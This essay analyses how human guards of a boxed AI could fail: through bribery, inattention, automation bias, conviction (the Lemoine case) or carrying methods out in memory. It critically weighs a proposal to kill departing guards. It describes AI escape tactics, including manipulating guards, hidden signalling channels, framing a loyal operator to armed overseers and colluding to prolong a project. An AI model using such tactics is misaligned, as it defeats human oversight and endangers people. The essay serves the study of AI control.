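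Gene Palmer, a corrections officer, helped without understanding what he was doing. Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* reports Scott's finding that Mitchell hid blades in frozen hamburger meat, which Palmer carried to Matt. Palmer had been trading favors with Matt for some time. He told the police that Matt gave him paintings and information about other inmates in return for paint, brushes and other favors. Delivering the meat must have seemed like another favor.

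The claim about prison guards is true in this case, but it isn't very reassuring. Matt and Sweat got the few objects they needed from two employees who had come to like them or profit from them, and nobody had to decide to free them. Neither employee seems to have been easily swayed by abstract arguments, so hiring for firmness of mind would probably not have screened them out. The AI-box game leaves out this route, but a boxed AI might have a better chance of escaping if it asked a technician to move a cable than if it asked a gatekeeper to release it.

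Mitchell's failure to appear with the car, however, is some evidence that people can still refuse after giving in many times. She had broken serious rules for the two men over months, but she did not take the step that would have openly tied her to the escape. A gatekeeper like Mitchell might do the AI many favors and then refuse to let it out. A laboratory could not rely on this, since Mitchell refused too late to keep the men inside.

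A single escape can't show how often staff give way. Thousands of people work in New York's prisons, and nearly all of them deal with inmates for years without helping one escape. But BTPM (2018), a public broadcaster in western New York, reported that the Inspector General had found another improper relationship between an inmate and a civilian worker at Clinton in 2017. By then everyone at the prison knew that Mitchell had gone to prison for what she did.

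### Guards who stop looking

Matt and Sweat also depended on people not paying attention. Sweat spent 85 nights outside his cell, working in the tunnels under the prison. Officers were supposed to count the inmates during the night, and a proper count would have found his bed empty. Scott called the counts "grossly inadequate". She also found that staff had not searched the bags of employees coming to work and had searched cells poorly, as the Associated Press reported in *Investigation finds major security lapses in prison breakout*. She considered these lapses longstanding. Her office's 2018 report included photographs of unauthorized sleeping kits that officers in state prisons had used on duty.

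People get worse at watching for rare events even when they are trying hard. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after Britain's air force became concerned that radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a plain dial with a pointer that moved one small step every second. About 24 times an hour, the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. People missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26 percent in the second, and slightly more over the remaining hour.

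Mackworth's observers had a simple task and knew exactly what to look for. A guard of a boxed AI has a harder task and is less sure what to look for. The outer guard in the hypothetical laboratory who watches the generator's meter doesn't know what an escape attempt would look like, and he may go for years without seeing one. He has some advantages over Mackworth's observers, since he can take breaks and talk to a colleague. Mackworth found that regular rests prevented much of the decline, but they won't make the guard expect something that has never happened to him.

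Software can do the watching while the guard checks what it flags, but this creates a different problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system, and deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from about 82 percent to 46 percent.

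These radiologists had the image on the screen and the training to read it, so they could have disagreed. Experience helped, but even the experts got most of the images wrong after a bad suggestion. A guard who reviews a boxed AI's answers after a filter has marked them safe is in a similar position. The filter may be wrong precisely when the AI has found a way to fool it. The guard also lacks the radiologists' long record of cases in which someone later established the truth.

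AI companies have already had trouble noticing what their own systems did. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which the company's models acted on real websites without anyone intending it. One case dated from July, and Fortune reported that detecting and disclosing it took about two months. The delay shows how long an event can go unnoticed when a company runs very large numbers of tests and people look closely at only some of them. It is not an estimate of how slow a guard would be, because nobody was guarding that model as a laboratory would guard a boxed AI.

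Even attentive and incorruptible guards would not be enough if the box were faulty. For example, the agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did not need to persuade a guard.

### Guards with convictions of their own

A guard can also side with an AI because he believes that doing so is right. The best-known case is Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, whose story Nitasha Tiku told in the Washington Post in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022). In the fall of 2021, Lemoine began testing whether LaMDA, Google's system for generating chatbots, would produce discriminatory or hateful language. He talked with LaMDA about religion, noticed that it wrote about its rights and personhood, and became convinced that it was sentient, meaning that it could have feelings and experiences.

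He took his claims to Google's management, which investigated and rejected them. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and later told Wired that LaMDA had asked him to find one. He also spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct by Google. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Before he lost access to his account, he sent a message to about 200 colleagues asking them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away. He published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA, and Google dismissed him in July 2022.

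Lemoine had much of what one would look for in a guard, though he was not a gatekeeper and tried to release only information. He was technically trained, had worked at the company for years, and had the job of finding faults in the system. Once he came to believe his employer was in the wrong, he saw the confidentiality rules as part of the problem, and the threat of losing his job did not stop him. A penalty is much better at deterring a guard who is tempted by money than one who thinks he is protecting someone.

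LaMDA was also a weak system by the standards of 2026, and there is no sign that anyone had set it to win Lemoine over. A more capable AI with a reason to seek allies might win over more people. But guards today have probably used chatbots for years and may be less impressed by one that writes movingly about its inner life. Whether that makes them safer depends partly on whether Lemoine was mistaken. If a future AI does have feelings, letting it out may still be wrong, even if the guard who defends it is right about the ethics.

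In Google's reply to Lemoine, a spokesman said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that the company knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims about it. This gives a rough hint of how common such cases are. If the true rate were one in 300, a figure chosen only for illustration, a laboratory that went through 80 gatekeepers in ten years would have about a 23 percent chance of employing at least one person like Lemoine. Others may have privately agreed with him and kept quiet, which would make the rate higher. A gatekeeper who kept quiet would also be more dangerous than one who wrote to his managers.

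Lemoine formed his conviction by talking to the machine, but others might already hold theirs when they start the job. Axios (2026) reported on November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI head Sam Altman publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

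Anthropic answered that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, as Newsweek (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

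The dispute is weak evidence that anyone would let an AI out of its box. The employees in the Axios report are anonymous, and the number who hold the view is unknown. A person can also believe that a superintelligence should eventually make many decisions and still be horrified by the idea of one guard releasing an untested AI on his own authority. Anyone who wants to trust an AI with that much power has an especially strong reason to first make sure its aims are good.

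But the view that AI ought to be in charge does remove one obstacle. Most guards would see release as a disaster to avoid, or at best as a risk that someone else should decide on. A guard who holds this view thinks release should happen at some point, and he only has to be convinced that this AI is the right one. He would then resemble the people who already supported a petition before the chat and needed encouragement to sign it. The companies that build advanced AI are also likely to recruit guards from their own staff, where such views may be more common than elsewhere.

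An employer could ask applicants what they think about handing power to AI, and some would answer honestly. But their answers wouldn't cover opinions they formed later, on the job. Lemoine, for example, formed his view of LaMDA while testing it for hate speech.

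## What a guard who leaves can carry out

Google could not undo what Lemoine had come to believe about LaMDA by ending his access to it. Every guard who leaves a boxed AI keeps their memories and opinions, and exit risk is the chance that these lead to the harm the box is meant to prevent. Harm that a rival company was about to cause anyway doesn't count, because the guard made no difference.

A guard might take out knowledge, such as a cheaper way to train an AI. He might leave with changed aims, such as building an unboxed copy of the AI he guarded. Or he might carry a harmful message or plan whose purpose he does not understand. For example, a guard whose parents grow potatoes could bring home a recipe for a blight spray, unaware that the AI designed it to do something else.

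An employer would need a different way to detect each of these. An honest guard who knows a dangerous method can tell an interviewer about it, but a guard whose aims have changed has a reason to lie. The operator with the spray recipe would pass even a perfect lie detector test, because he believes he is only helping his parents.

### Five premises

The case for worrying about a departing guard depends on five premises:

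1. The AI can give him something that would lead to serious harm outside the box.
2. He still has it when he leaves.
3. He has the means to use it, or can get them.
4. Nobody stops him.
5. The harm would not have happened without him.

If each premise had a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of disaster from one guard would be about 3 percent. At 10 percent each, it would be 1 in 100,000. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier exposes six people every three months, or 240 in ten years. If the guards' chances were independent, a 3 percent chance per guard would make at least one disaster almost certain over that time, while a 1 in 100,000 chance would put the total risk at about a quarter of a percent. But the chances are not independent. For example, if the AI can't design anything dangerous, none of the 240 guards can carry out a dangerous design.

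### The guard as the AI's hands

There are good reasons to doubt that a boxed AI could give a guard anything so harmful. It would have to know something dangerous that people outside don't, and in a sealed room it can't run chemistry or biology experiments to check its ideas. Other operators may read the same answers and notice something odd. The AI also has no reason to plan this unless it cares what happens after the guard leaves.

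Some of these doubts are weaker than they look. An operator who wants a drug for a resistant infection will probably run experiments for the AI, because it can't design a good drug without them. He may also learn enough about the bacterium to make the infection worse, even if the AI didn't intend that.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its makers hope to get miraculous new technology. If people could not have invented the technology themselves, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand. Because she follows the AI's advice in the outside world, it can act through her without persuading her to open the box. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude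 that the makers lose the safety of the box once they let the AI affect the world enough to be useful.

This explains well how a guard could do harm without knowing it, but the conclusion is too strong, because some answers are hard to find and easy to check. If the AI splits a large number into two factors, an operator can multiply them to check the answer. A drug is harder to check, since a trial may show that it cures patients but miss an effect that appears ten years later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick you. That seems right for a complicated machine, but much less so for a short recipe in which a chemist recognizes every step. Makers who limit the AI to checkable answers would lose some of its usefulness but keep some of the safety.

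If the argument is right, departing guards are also a smaller part of the problem. If the laboratory sent a harmful drug design from the AI to a factory, the design would leave the box with the company's approval even if no guard ever left, and the kill-on-exit rule would not prevent it. A departing guard adds to the danger mainly by carrying out things the laboratory never reviewed, such as the spray recipe.

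### What fits in a guard's memory

A careful search can stop a guard from taking out papers and memory sticks, but not what he remembers. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 how fast people store information in long-term memory, and *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many tests offered a choice of answers, so even a vague memory would help. Often, a comparison group that had never seen the material took the same test, which showed how many answers people could guess. Landauer worked out how much information people had kept and divided it by the time they had spent learning it. He got about two bits a second for every kind of material, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no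 question.

An eight-hour shift lasts 28,800 seconds, so at this rate a guard would retain 57,600 bits, or about 7 kilobytes. Over thirty shifts, he would retain about 216 kilobytes. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about a terabyte at eight bits per parameter, so he would need about 380,000 years of daily shifts to memorize it all.

Landauer's estimate is rough, but no plausible correction to it would let a guard carry out a large model in his head. Merkle thought the estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) mentions a detailed published critique of it, to which Landauer replied. An exceptional guard might also learn faster than most people, but even at ten times Landauer's rate he would need about 38,000 years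 to memorize the model.

A method is much smaller than a model. At one byte per letter, 216 kilobytes is about 36,000 words, the length of a short book, though some of what the guard remembers would have nothing to do with the method. For comparison, Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an adult English speaker has learned roughly 12.5 million bits about the language, nearly all of it word meanings. Their best guess for syntax, the rules for putting words together, was only about 700 bits. At Landauer's rate, a person could store that in six minutes. Children take years to learn syntax because they have to work out the rules from examples, but a boxed AI could state the rules of its method directly.

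A method the guard remembers may still fail. It might depend on hundreds of exact settings, and getting one wrong could waste months of work. To prevent this, the AI could quiz him on the details every day until he knew them, perhaps while pretending to check that he had understood its answers.

Changed aims take up almost no memory, so Landauer's figures don't rule out a guard leaving with them. The aims may still fade, as most of the persuasive effect did in the debate experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But a guard who has decided to build an AI can join people who agree with him, and they may keep him committed.

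### What a method is worth without computing power

A person could have remembered the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes experiments that compared it with an older design called the LSTM. With about 10^15 operations of training, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much computing to match the Transformer, and at about 10^17 operations it needed 28 times as much. The researchers extrapolated that it would have needed about 91 times as much at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017. A guard who had carried this design out of a laboratory in 2016 would have had something valuable, but mostly to people with a lot of computers.

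The Transformer may be typical in this respect. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or even hurt in small training runs and become more useful as the runs grow. This is a problem for the boxed AI as well as the guard, because if the AI can only test its method on the computers in the inner room, it may not be able to tell whether the method will work in a run a thousand times larger.

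*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, provides some evidence on how much computing a leading model needs, with data on the company's models going back to 2023. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan wrote that better methods have been the main source of growth in what models can do. But he also called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

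Both of Kaplan's claims matter for a departing guard. If methods drive most of the progress, a method from a very capable AI could be worth a great deal. But 10^26 operations still cost far more than a private person can afford. A good AI chip from 2023 could do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 8,000 years. Renting enough chips to finish within months would cost about $140 million at two dollars an hour per chip. A method that cut the work a hundredfold would reduce that to $1.4 million, which a guard with a few rich friends might raise.

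He might also start from a model that anyone can download. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and then improve at tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. 机器之心 gives figures from Kaplan's article for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. A guard who knew a much better way to do the later training could thus skip the pretraining. But these scores don't measure the cost of the later training, which might also be too expensive for him.

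Even a good idea usually takes many experiments to get right. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work. In his model, progress is proportional to researchers' labor to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45, so a group with the same labor but a hundredth of the computing makes about an eighth of the progress. A lone guard would be short of both labor and computing. If the AI gave him a finished method that worked the first time, he could skip most of the experiments, but he would have to trust an AI that may never have tried the method at full scale.

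Other AI developers are better placed to use a method than the guard is, and a guard who can't afford a data center could sell what he knows to someone who owns one. When METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company may have other reasons for secrecy, but this one makes sense only if its rivals could use the information.

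### What A. Q. Khan took, and what he still needed

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan did something similar with nuclear technology. In May 1972 he started work at FDO, a Dutch laboratory that was a contractor for Urenco. The Netherlands, Britain and Germany had set up Urenco to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, with further enrichment, a bomb. Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) records that Khan got a job translating German centrifuge designs in late 1974 and had 16 days of unsupervised access to them. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact information for nearly 100 suppliers.

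Khan's aims may have changed while he was in the job. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, mentions no sign that he joined in 1972 to steal anything. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. According to Laufer, though, Dutch intelligence started watching Khan soon after he arrived because he kept asking about things outside his own work. If his aims did change in 1974, even a very thorough check in 1972 would have missed it.

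A search at the gate might have stopped Khan from taking the blueprints, but probably not the list of suppliers, which he could have memorized. Mollica and Piantadosi report Landauer's estimate that remembering a word takes about 30 to 50 bits. If each supplier's name and town came to three new words, Khan could have learned 100 suppliers in about two hours. He didn't need to, because his employer let him take documents home to translate.

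Pakistani officials used the list to buy parts through dummy companies and agents in Europe, as Time reported in *PAKISTAN*. In 1976, one Dutch firm supplied 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuges. The firm's name became public only after a law student in Tilburg wrote about it in his university's newspaper, according to *The Khan Affair*, an American diplomatic cable.

Khan needed much more than he had carried out. Pakistan had started buying parts in August 1975, before he left the Netherlands, and in July 1976 its prime minister put him in charge of uranium enrichment, with his own laboratory. He also kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information after he went home, according to *Part 1: the Khan Affair*. His laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, but Pakistan did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s, about ten years after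 he left. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told The Christian Science Monitor that there is "no secret" to making a bomb and that the hard part is getting the material (*The spread of nuclear know-how*).

For a guard who wants to build an AI, the nearest equivalent to bomb-grade uranium is computing power. It is easier to get, since companies rent it out by the hour, and a training run takes months, while Pakistan's enrichment program took years. He could also copy a working AI, unlike a centrifuge. But A. Q. Khan's main advantage was a government that already wanted what he knew. A guard who found such a backer, whether a state or a company, would have little trouble paying for the computers. A guard who unknowingly carried a plan from the AI would never look for a backer, so the AI would have to choose a plan he could fund himself.

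### Whether anyone would stop him, and whether it would matter

The laboratory knows who its guards are, and it could ask the police or an intelligence service to watch them after they leave. A former guard who suddenly tries to rent 10,000 chips would attract attention. This is a good objection to the idea that a guard could build an AI in secret, but the people watching him might not stop him. According to Laufer, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan because they wanted to keep monitoring him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison, but he won an appeal two years later because he had not received a proper summons.

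Training is harder to detect when it takes less computing power. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state AI safety laws, set the threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 operations, and 机器之心 notes that many leading Claude models fall below it. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, the user backslashN worried about how Kaplan's disclosure would affect Plan A, an international proposal under which developers would publish their methods. Under the plan, publishing would be safe because inspectors would monitor every group of computers large enough to use the methods. If much smaller groups are enough, the inspectors may miss some. Another participant replied that covert projects now looked easier than the people who wrote the plan had assumed.

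Vladimir Nesov, a third participant, was less alarmed. Kaplan's statement covered only most of the Claude models from 2026, so the most capable ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov reasoned that if one of these had used 3 × 10^26, and newer methods had since cut the requirement to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, and matching the newest models would take more. Anthropic has not published these numbers, so Nesov was guessing, but a low figure for most models doesn't establish how much computing a dangerous one needs.

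None of this would catch the operator who brings home a spray recipe, because he doesn't rent chips or contact a foreign government. The police would need a reason to test the spray, and the best reason would be knowing that the recipe came from the AI. The operator would probably tell anyone who asked what he was doing, so an employer could at least ask departing guards to report any advice from the AI that they plan to use.

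The harm might also have happened without the guard. Laboratories often find the same methods independently, and if a rival would have found this one six months later, the guard only brought the harm forward by six months. That could still matter a great deal if people would have used the six months to make AI safer. Pakistan might have built a bomb without Khan, since its atomic energy commission was running a competing program and later developed the country's first nuclear weapons. Libya seems less likely to have received centrifuges from Pakistan without him. Laufer dates the first deliveries to 1997, more than twenty years after Khan left his job in the Netherlands.

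How much a departing guard's knowledge matters depends on how far the AI is ahead of the rest of the world. If its best ideas are only a few months ahead, others will soon discover most of what he could take out. If they are ten years ahead, he may know something that nobody else would find for a decade, and people outside would have a harder time recognizing it as dangerous.

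## The proposal to kill guards when they leave

A laboratory can search a departing guard's bag but not his memory, and the police may not notice what he does after he goes home. The kill-on-exit rule is meant to solve this problem by having the laboratory kill every exposed guard who leaves, whether or not he has done anything wrong. The idea comes from forum discussions of AI boxing and has no known author.

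The fear behind the proposal goes back at least to the 1990s. Billy Brown warned on a mailing list that a superhuman AI might give people valuable programs containing "seeds of itself". In his reply, *Re: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*, Atkins (1998) imagined a company that keeps such an AI in a physically secure room, with very strict procedures for the people who deal with it. Neither of them suggested killing anyone.

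The argument for the rule is that a guard may have taken in something that would cause a catastrophe outside the box. No interview can prove that he hasn't, because he may lie or may not know. A dead guard can't build, sell or repeat anything. The catastrophe might kill everyone alive. If 8 billion people would die, killing the guard saves more lives than it takes, on average, whenever the chance that he would cause the catastrophe is above one in 8 billion, and nobody could show that the chance is lower than that.

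A threshold that low would justify killing almost anyone who had been near the AI, including the technician who repaired the terminal and the chemist who read the drug design. The calculation also leaves out how guards would behave while still at work. The lower of the two illustrative figures given earlier for exit risk is 1 in 100,000 per guard, or about 0.24 percent in total over ten years. If the rule raised the chance of releasing the AI by 1 in 33,000 for each of the 80 gatekeepers employed in that time, and release is as bad as anything a departing guard might do, the rule would have no net benefit.

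If the higher figure of 3 percent per guard is right, the rule could prevent much more harm. But managers who believed that figure would have more reason to switch off the AI than to kill departing guards.

Even a small laboratory would kill a lot of people. The hypothetical one exposes six people in each crew and changes crews every three months, so it would kill 24 people a year. If it treated all twelve crew members as exposed, because operators talk over dinner, it would kill 48. Managers who wanted each guard to learn less might shorten the stay to thirty days, which would raise the number to about 146. Longer stays would mean fewer deaths but give each guard more time to memorize a dangerous method or grow fond of the AI.

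Using the AI less would reduce the number of exposed guards without killing any of them. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) recommends using a fully capable AI only a limited number of times. In his example, each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error, so 1,000 questions have about a 90 percent chance of producing none. Four operators each asking ten questions a day would finish in 25 days. The laboratory would then need only one crew, exposing six guards instead of 240.

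### The craftsmen in the First Emperor's tomb

The best-known story of killing workers to protect a secret concerns China's First Emperor, who died in 210 BC. The historian Sima Qian told it about a century later in *Records of the Grand Historian*. Craftsmen had fitted the emperor's tomb with rivers of mercury and crossbows set to shoot intruders. After the burial, someone warned that the craftsmen knew about the treasure and might talk. Officials shut the middle gate and lowered the outer one while the craftsmen were still inside, and none came out.

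Nobody has confirmed the story, since archaeologists have not opened the burial chamber. High levels of mercury in the soil above it fit one detail of Sima Qian's description. Archaeologists have also found laborers' graves nearby, but these don't show that officials sealed anyone in. Historians are cautious about Sima Qian's stories of the emperor's cruelty because he wrote under the next dynasty, which had an interest in making the previous one look bad.

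Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence that the method works. Sima Qian described the crossbows and the mercury, so either the knowledge had survived or he was repeating guesses. The officials who planned the tomb presumably also knew what was in it.

They also had an easier task than the laboratory would. They had to silence the craftsmen only once, after the work was finished, and the craftsmen apparently didn't expect it. The laboratory would have to recruit a new crew every three months, and the recruits would eventually ask what had happened to the previous crew.

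### A room that explodes if the guard breaks out

A much narrower rule would kill a guard only for escaping while the AI is running. Yudkowsky predicted in 2002 that people would argue for a larger box "consisting of a sealed lab", though he thought the idea moot if humans can't keep the AI in. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a sealed room in detail in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They thought it elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

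The operator sits in a glass box inside two nested concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum separating each box from the next. The outer concrete box has a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Airtight doors lead through the layers. The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can read its screen through the glass but can't reach the hardware. He types by blocking laser beams. Sensors monitor the pressure in both near-vacuums. If he breaks the glass, air leaks into the gap and the pressure rises. The system then erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with him in it.

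The operator can leave safely at any time by blocking one particular beam, which ends the session, disconnects the explosives, fills the gaps with air and unlocks the doors. He still remembers the session when he walks out, so the explosives do not reduce exit risk. Cohen and colleagues did not intend them to, because they designed the room for an AI that would not care what happened after the session. They included the operator because some answers, such as a promising research plan, need a person to judge them, and they don't count him as a safety measure.

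As a rule about killing, this has advantages. The operator always has a safe way out, so he doesn't need to side with the AI to save his life. Nobody has to decide to kill him or listen to his last words.

But a faulty seal could kill him as well. Cohen and colleagues write that the operator's job would be much less dangerous than a coal miner's, but they don't give a calculation. In the United States, a coal miner's chance of dying at work has been roughly one in 5,000 a year in recent years. An operator who works 250 sessions a year would face the same risk if false alarms set off the explosives once in 1.25 million sessions. For his job to be much safer than the miner's, false alarms would have to be even rarer. Engineers could perhaps build an alarm that reliable, but running the room for a few months wouldn't be enough to test it.

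Most of the design work goes into stopping the operator from signaling to the outside during a session. Cohen and colleagues assume that information can travel only by light, gravitational waves, moving matter, or waves in matter such as sound. Sound worries them most, because the glass box needs a solid support, which can carry vibrations. They would cancel these vibrations and mask any that remained with random noise. They also consider neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. An operator could in theory signal by moving around and blocking some of them, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

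In an online discussion of the room, Cohen wrote that the laboratory would shut the AI down or change the room if people discovered another way to send information. If the AI discovered it first, he added, nobody outside would know how to detect the signal. A critic replied that an undetected signal could still do damage, since it might move matter or leak into some other channel. Cohen agreed that he had been hasty, but still thought an unknown channel unlikely. The critic also objected that people can prove a channel impossible only under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI may well understand physics better than its makers. Cohen accepted that his case rested on an assumption about physics, but thought the assumption extremely likely to be true for a person or computer with a limited supply of energy.

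The critic is right that no one can prove a box has no unknown channels. But that objection applies to every box, and an unknown channel would have to rely on little more than a human body and a computer. An operator who leaves with the AI's ideas in his head seems a much bigger worry, at least if the AI's goals extend to what he does next.

### Shooting guards who side with the AI

A participant in another online discussion proposed something between these two rules. Disciplined military types would talk with the AI, with orders to shoot anyone who showed signs of taking it out of the box. A second brigade, forbidden to talk with the AI, would have the same job and carry a list of warning signs for when to shoot to kill.

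The second brigade is the better half of the idea, because its members can't be persuaded by arguments they never hear. Byzantine Laser suggested a milder version, in which people who have little or no contact with the AI control the computers and their outside links. A guard who stays loyal also has a chance of going home.

Even a fairly accurate list of warning signs could lead the brigade to shoot mostly loyal guards. Suppose one exposed guard in 100 sides with the AI, and the list identifies nine out of ten of these but also wrongly flags one loyal guard in 20. Out of 240 exposed guards, the brigade would shoot about 14, of whom about 12 would be loyal. A better list would help, but nobody knows which signs to include because nobody has seen a guard try to free a superintelligence.

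Blake Lemoine would have been easy to identify, because he told his managers what he thought about LaMDA and wrote to 200 colleagues. A guard who kept his opinion to himself would be harder to spot, and after the first shooting everyone would keep quiet. An operator who found one of the AI's arguments convincing would risk his life by reporting it, although the laboratory needs to know. The brigade would also miss an operator who takes home the AI's recipe for a blight spray for his parents' potatoes, since he hasn't sided with anyone.

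The AI could also use the brigade against guards who resist it. If an operator kept catching its tricks, the AI could put a message on her screen falsely thanking her for agreeing to help. The brigade would then have to decide whether to shoot her, even though she was the best guard they had.

### How condemned guards would behave

Under the full kill-on-exit rule, the laboratory would first have to find people willing to work there. Some would volunteer. Soldiers have gone on missions they did not expect to survive, and a parent whose child died of an infection might give her life for a cure. But the laboratory needs 24 such people a year for the exposed jobs alone, and the operators among them must be able to judge a drug design.

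Many of the people most likely to apply would be bad choices. Someone who is terminally ill has little to lose by signing up, but the AI could offer to cure her. An idealist who would die for strangers might open the box if she believed it would save millions of them. Prisoners on death row would have no reason to be loyal to anyone.

A condemned guard has a strong reason to side with the AI, because the laboratory will kill him even if he refuses to release it, whereas an ordinary guard would go home at the end of his stay. If he thinks there is even a one in ten chance that the AI would protect him, releasing it is his best hope. The AI's best argument would be the laboratory's own plan to kill him in six weeks, so it wouldn't need to invent a disaster or promise him wealth. He might still refuse, because an unfriendly AI could kill his children as well.

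The threat of death also wouldn't keep him loyal. A penalty deters people only if they can avoid it by behaving well, and the kill-on-exit rule treats loyal and disloyal guards the same. By contrast, a participant in the forum thread that Byzantine Laser started said that prisons hold their prisoners partly because disloyal jailers are punished. Another participant mentioned Lima syndrome, in which captors come to sympathize with their captives. A condemned guard would have more reason to sympathize than most captors, because the same people would have locked him and the AI in the same building.

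Less dramatic forms of disloyalty might be more common. A guard who will be killed when he leaves will want to stay, so he may work slowly, ask for another three months, or score the AI's answers in whatever way keeps the project going. The AI also benefits from a longer project, so the two could prolong it together without ever discussing it.

The laboratory could try to avoid all this by keeping the rule secret. The guards would then think the job was ordinary and behave accordingly until their last day. But the secret would be hard to keep for long. Families would ask where their relatives were, and new crews would notice that nobody had ever met a former guard. Suppose 50 people know about the killings, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing the secret, independent of the others. The chance that it comes out within ten years is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent.

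The worst time for the guards to discover the plan would be in the middle of their stay. Twelve people who had just learned that their employer meant to kill them would control the doors, the generator and the keys to the outside connection. They could wreck the facility or use the AI to bargain for their lives. The AI might even alert them to the plan, if it noticed that its operators never came back and asked the new guards whether they had heard from any of the previous ones. If it guessed right, the guards would have good reason to trust it more than the people who had hired them.

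### The people who do the killing

Somebody has to carry out the rule, and a guard who knows he is about to die will probably talk. He may shout the formula he memorized, or beg the outer guard to pass on a message. The outer guard has then heard something the AI produced, so the rule requires killing him too when he leaves.

The chain of killings would go on forever only if every killing exposed another person. If each killing exposes one more person with probability r, each original death leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) deaths, counting the original. If r is one half, the laboratory would kill 48 people a year instead of 24.

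A machine could do the killing instead, as in Cohen's room, and then nobody would have to listen. But the laboratory would need to be sure that the AI could never operate or fake the trigger. An AI that could credibly threaten to set off the machine could coerce every guard in the building. People would also have to handle the body and any notes the guard had left, and those notes could carry a message as well as speech could.

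### When only the reports leave

Even if the laboratory solved all of these problems and no exposed guard ever left alive, the AI would still have a channel to the world through any reports the operators send out. The laboratory runs the AI to get something out of it, such as a drug, and nobody gets the drug if the reports stay inside. In that case, the laboratory might as well switch the AI off and spare the guards.

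People outside will also act on what comes through that channel. In a story posted to a mailing list in 2001, visitors to a boxed AI leave with gifts such as stock tips and a pill that cures schizophrenia, and soon they want the AI to run a mutual fund and develop more drugs. Killing the visitors would silence them, but patients who took the pill could make the same demands.

The rule does narrow the channel. By the earlier estimate, a guard might remember the equivalent of a 36,000-word book after thirty shifts. His report on a drug could be a thousand words, and several chemists could check it and reject any step they didn't understand before anyone acted on it, whereas nobody reviews what a former guard tells his friends. This is the most convincing argument for keeping exposed guards from leaving.

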